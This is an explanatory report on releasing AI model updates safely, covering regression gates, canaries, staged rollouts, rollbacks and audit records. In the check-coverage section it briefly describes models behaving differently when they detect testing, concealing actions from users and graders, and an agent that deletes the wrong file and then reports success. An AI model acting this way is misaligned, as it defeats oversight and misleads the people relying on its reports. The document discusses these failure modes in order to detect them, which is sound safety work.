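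The gate's 40 metrics take about nine hours to run on the new version, the live version and the last fully evaluated version. A harmless update fails about four of the comparisons by chance, and rerunning those on Thursday with 2,740 new items each takes a little over an hour.

On Thursday night, the company replays 200,000 recorded conversations through the new and live versions. On Friday, reviewers read the flagged replies while expert testers use the new version and write down their concerns before seeing any scores. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update because its test results were good, despite its testers' unease. Under this schedule, if a tester raises even one specific concern, the company holds the update until somebody has measured the behavior, which may take only a few hundred graded replies.

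The canary starts on Monday, so that staff are available for the rest of the week, and nobody widens access on a Friday. At each limited stage, the company compares the new version with a control group of the same size. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) recommends this for rollouts at Uber to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which combining unequal groups creates a false difference. Most of the new version's data come from Thursday to Sunday, so if the control group stayed the same size throughout, differences between weekdays and weekends could look like effects of the update.

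Developers freeze the next update while the current one is still in its canary, but they start the next update's canary only after the current update has reached everyone. If the current canary fails, staff hold both updates, because the next one may have inherited the fault, as GPT-5.5 inherited its goblin habit.

One person can stop an update, but resuming it requires a written reason and two people, including the safety lead. A mistaken release may harm people, which is worse than the few days' delay a mistaken stop usually causes.

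### How much harm reaches users

The number of extra harmful conversations before a reversal is

exposure = *N* × *r* × *s* × *t*

where *N* is the number of conversations a day, *r* is the added harm rate, *s* is the share of traffic on the new version and *t* is the number of days until reversal. Suppose an update adds 20 cases per 100,000 conversations. Three days at full traffic give 10,000,000 × 0.0002 × 1 × 3 = 6,000 extra cases, and three days at 1% give 60. A fault that went unnoticed through both limited stages would cause 60 + 800 = 860 before the full release.

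Detection takes longer at a smaller share because evidence accumulates more slowly, but the comparison between 6,000 and 60 assumes equal detection times. The table shows how long the company needs to detect each of two increases from a starting rate of 10 per 100,000. It uses the canary formula and assumes equal groups and an error-free grader.

| Share of traffic on the new version | Time to detect a rise to 30 per 100,000 | Time to detect a rise to 12 per 100,000 |
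|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.2 days | 340 days |
| 1% | 15 hours | 34 days |
| 10% | 1.5 hours | 3.4 days |
| 50% | 18 minutes | 16 hours |

Detecting the larger rise takes about 62,000 conversations with the new version, which contain about 12 extra harmful cases regardless of the version's share of traffic. A smaller share only reduces the harm that occurs while staff confirm the fault and reverse the update. If that takes a day, it adds 20 cases at a 1% share and 1,000 at 50%. Cutting the canary from 1% to 0.1% would prevent 18 cases, but detection would take almost the whole week.

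The smaller rise is harder to catch. A three-day canary at 1% would detect it less than 20% of the time. Four days at 10% would detect it about 85% of the time, but only if the company graded all 8 million conversations in the two groups. If both stages missed it, the update would cause 200 extra cases a day after full release.

Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe the same problem at LinkedIn. In their example, a new feature cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks loses more money than testing it on 50% for two days, and still does not reveal the loss. Running a test beyond the first week adds little precision, probably because the same people keep returning. Xu and colleagues advise teams to move quickly to 50% of users once the risk looks small, then stay there for at least a week.

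That advice works when the risk is a small, recoverable loss of revenue. If an update causes 20 extra harmful cases per 100,000, running it at a 50% share for a week would produce 7,000 of them. For serious harms, a company should keep the share small and put more effort into replays, which expose no users.

### Running a full evaluation at the same time

Suppose a six-month time trigger requires a full evaluation of version 20. The company stores an exact copy and gives it to the evaluators on the Monday version 20 reaches all users. They report four weeks later, on the day version 24 is due to reach everyone. By then, the company has released versions 21 to 23 based on the faster checks.

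If version 20 fails, staff should assume that every later version has the same fault until tests show otherwise. Returning to the previous week's version would not help. The company would instead:

1. Stop all releases except fixes, and tighten a filter or switch off a tool the same day if that limits the harm.
2. Run the failed tests on the live version, without waiting to repeat the whole evaluation.
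3. If the harm is severe and no restriction contains it, restore the last version that passed a full evaluation, even if it is six months old.
4. Search stored conversations for cases in which the fault has already caused harm, and warn affected customers.
5. Find the update that introduced the fault by testing stored versions, halving the range each time.

With 26 versions since the last successful evaluation, the search takes at most five rounds. If each run of the failed test takes two days, staff could find the responsible update within ten days. This assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared.

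If version 20 passes, it becomes the new reference for the regression gate. Version 24 does not, because nobody has fully evaluated it.

The gate needs to compare each update with both the reference version and the live version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated rules for approving a series of updates to diagnostic software. In one simulation, each update lost 2.5 percentage points on one measure of accuracy and gained 1.25 on another, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. The rules tolerated losses of up to 5 points. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version kept approving updates until both measures were well below their starting levels.

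Comparing updates only with the first version failed in a different simulation, where the software improved at first, then alternately worsened and improved. Later versions could lose much of the early gain and still compare well with the original. Rules that compared each update with every previously approved version worked better in both simulations, without greatly reducing approvals of good updates.

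*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the guarantees behind those stricter rules assume that the data stay the same over time. Users' conversations change, so they don't meet this assumption.

### Restoring the old version

When an update crosses a limit, staff should restore the old version before looking for the cause. Hilton (2017), in *Reliable releases and rollbacks*, describes this as Google's policy and says that nobody there treats a rollback as an attack on the team that made the change. A hasty patch may fail to fix the fault or add another. AWS recommends putting customers first by rolling back even before anyone knows whether the new version is responsible.

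During the limited stages, the old version still serves at least 90% of users, so engineers can return everyone to it by changing a routing rule, provided it has enough spare capacity. After full release, the company needs servers ready to run the old version again. Google describes keeping two complete copies of a service, which makes switching back easy but doubles the resources required. The invented company could keep a second copy for two days after each weekly release, raising its average server needs by 29%. Without one, a rollback might take 24 hours, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4o. If traffic moved back evenly over that day, a fault that added 2,000 cases a day would cause another 1,000 cases during the rollback.

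A prompt fix, which is a change to the system prompt, can reduce harm within minutes, so it is useful during a rollback. But it leaves the learned behavior in the weights. When GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins in Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit, then published a command that let users remove the instruction. A prompt fix is also an update, so it should pass a shortened set of release tests. Staff should remove it once they restore the old version, because nobody has tested that version with the new prompt.

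**Changes that prevent a rollback.** An old version may be unable to read data that a newer one has written. If an update stores a chatbot's memories of users in a new format, the old software might ignore those memories or fail to load them after a rollback. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* recommends splitting such a change into two releases. The first can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. Engineers can then safely undo the second release, but not both, so AWS usually waits a few days between them. After a failed full evaluation, the company can return to a six-month-old version only if that version can read current data or engineers have built a way to convert it.

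**Emergency updates.** An urgent security fix may justify faster checks, but skipping them can cause a new failure. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, was gradually releasing a fix for a serious software vulnerability when engineers found that an internal testing tool could not handle it (Cloudflare, 2025). They switched off the tool through a system that sent changes to every server within seconds. This exposed an old bug, because nobody had used the off switch before on the type of rule that ran the tool. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Automated alerts prompted staff to declare an incident within three minutes, but reversing the change took them another 21 minutes.

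Even in an emergency, the invented company could require at least a short gate and a one-hour canary. At 1% of traffic, that canary would cover about 4,200 conversations. These would probably include only one extra case of a harm whose rate had risen by 20 per 100,000, but about 42 cases of a fault that affected 1% of conversations. Staff would run the remaining checks after the release and treat the update as provisional until it passed them.

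**Rehearsals.** Hilton recommends that a team that has not rolled back for a few weeks do so for practice, while the current release is healthy. AWS rehearses in a test environment with several servers. Engineers update half of them, then the rest, and then reverse the process, so that old and new versions have to work together. An AI company should also start conversations on the new version and continue them on the old one. Every few months, it should practise restoring its last fully evaluated version.

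A rehearsal should test the people as well as the software. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* reports that more than 200 staff practised emergency procedures in a drill in April 2026. Cloudflare had also added backup ways to log in to 18 important services, because an outage could disable the tools needed to repair it.

Automatic rollback does not replace checks before release. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) tested a rule that restored a robot's old software when performance fell more than 15% below its recent level. Researchers introduced three faults in each of four runs. The rule caught every fault in three runs but none in the fourth, where no drop exceeded 15%. A gate that tested each version before deployment rejected all the faulty ones, though the researchers had chosen faults large enough to make that likely.

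### What each check can catch

| Type of failure | Regression gate | Shadow deployment | Canary release | Staged rollout | Production monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and sudden | Yes, if the suite covers it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after full exposure |
| Gradual, over many updates | Only against a fixed reference | Only against a fixed reference | No | No | Yes, against a fixed baseline |
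| Rare and severe | Known cases only | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Limits the damage | Too late |
| Liked by users | If a metric covers it | If a grader looks for it | Ratings mislead; a grader can help | If experts look for it | If a grader looks for it |
| Caused by attackers | Known attacks only | Past attacks only | Poorly | Partly, as access widens | Yes, after attacks begin |
| Dependent on tools | Partly | Partly, with simulated tools | Yes, if common | Yes, if each permission has its own stage | Yes, if logs include tool use |
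| Hidden during tests | No | Partly | Yes, if visible in use | Yes, if visible in use | Yes, if visible in use |

A canary misses gradual decline because its control group uses last week's version. *Canary Analysis* (2018) explains that Google's canary software checks only whether the new version is "meaningfully worse" than the control and does not measure its absolute health. A control group kept on an older version for months would reveal the decline.

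A staged rollout does little to detect rare, severe harms, but it can limit them. For example, the company can keep a version away from live databases until it has tested the version on copies. The early stages provide evidence that the safeguards resist attacks only if the users include skilled testers who are trying to break them.

Shadow deployment is rated "partly" for failures hidden during tests because a model often cannot tell a replayed chat from a real one, but an agent is more likely to notice flaws in simulated tools. The later checks involve real use, so a model has less reason to behave as if it were being tested. However, a model that conceals an action from its user may also conceal it from the grader.

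Detecting tool failures depends heavily on what the company records. If an agent deletes the wrong file and then reports success, a grader that reads only the final reply will probably miss the error. The grader needs the sequence of commands and their results.

No check in the table reliably catches a new kind of failure that is both rare and severe, so developers still need to run slow tests for such failures before release.

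### Alternatives to more checking

The company could release updates once every four weeks. One team could then fully evaluate all 13 updates a year, and each canary could run longer. But a finished improvement would wait an average of two weeks for the next release, compared with three and a half days on a weekly schedule, not counting testing time. Each release would also contain four times as many changes. If each week's work has six parts, engineers would need up to five rounds of halving to find one faulty part among 24, compared with three rounds among six. A rollback would remove four weeks of improvements along with the fault.

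Some customers, such as hospitals, may prefer a frozen version they have tested for their own use. The company would have to keep old versions running and decide how to deliver security fixes to them, and the customer would keep the old version's faults. Abraham and Bucknall found that all nine developers they studied offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way to stay on one. Only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to.

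Customers who cannot freeze a model can test changes themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that they write down the behavior their product depends on and block any update that breaks it. They must pay for those tests, and they can block an update only if the provider lets them keep using the old version for a while.

If urgent fixes were released separately from improvements, a stricter filter could go out the day it passes a short set of tests, ahead of the 12-day schedule. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code* describes separate release systems for different kinds of change at Amazon, so a failed code update does not hold up the others. Separate releases would require extra testing, because each fix has to work with both the live model and the one about to replace it. Staff may also label an improvement as urgent to avoid the queue. Defining urgent fixes narrowly, for example as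 changes that only tighten a safeguard or restore a tested version, would make this harder.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter release rules for tools that can do serious damage and looser ones for assistants that can only read information. The stricter rules delay releases where a mistake would do the most harm, but the company has to reclassify an assistant whenever it gains new permissions.

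If total change between full evaluations is limited, earlier updates can use up the allowance, and later improvements then have to wait, perhaps for four weeks. A company that changes its model quickly would therefore need more evaluators or slower development.

Separating urgent fixes and limiting total change look like the best additions to the invented service's weekly schedule. Neither delays a routine update as long as total change stays within the limit. Monthly releases make more sense for retraining runs that combine many changes, especially when engineers cannot easily test the changes separately.

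### Records a reviewer should ask for

A written schedule shows only what a company intends to do. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) recommends that each update leave a package of evidence containing its test results, regressions and diagnostics, along with a description of what changed and the expected effects. A reviewer should ask for:

- **A complete log of updates**, including prompts, filters, tools and server software, with the time each change went live and the share of traffic it reached. The reviewer can compare the log with the results of fixed test prompts to look for unrecorded changes.
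- **Classification decisions**, showing who decided that an update did not need a full evaluation, and why.
- **All gate results**, including failures, retests and the smallest drop each metric could reliably detect.
- **Forecasts and limits with dates**, to show that staff set them before seeing the results. The reviewer can then compare forecasts from replays with rates after release.
- **Every override**, with the original objection, the names of those who approved the release and what happened afterwards.
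- **A timeline for each incident**, from the faulty change through the first warning and the decision to act to the completed rollback, with an estimate of exposure.
- **Emergency releases**, including which checks staff shortened and when they completed them.
- **Rollback rehearsals**, including failed ones, with the time each took.
- **Full evaluation reports**, each linked to an exact stored version, with a list of the versions released before the report arrived.

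A high pass rate alone doesn't show whether the updates were good or the gate missed their faults. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) reports 38 gate runs over four weeks, of which 36 passed. Both failures came in the first two runs, and no approved version later triggered a rollback under the gate's criteria. A reviewer can investigate by asking staff to run some deliberately faulty versions through the gate, without telling the people who interpret the results which versions are faulty.

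The reviewer should also choose a past update at random and ask staff to restore it in a test environment, with its original prompt, tools and filters, and rerun its gate tests. Scores will vary slightly between runs. But if staff cannot rebuild the version, they probably could not return users to it in an emergency.
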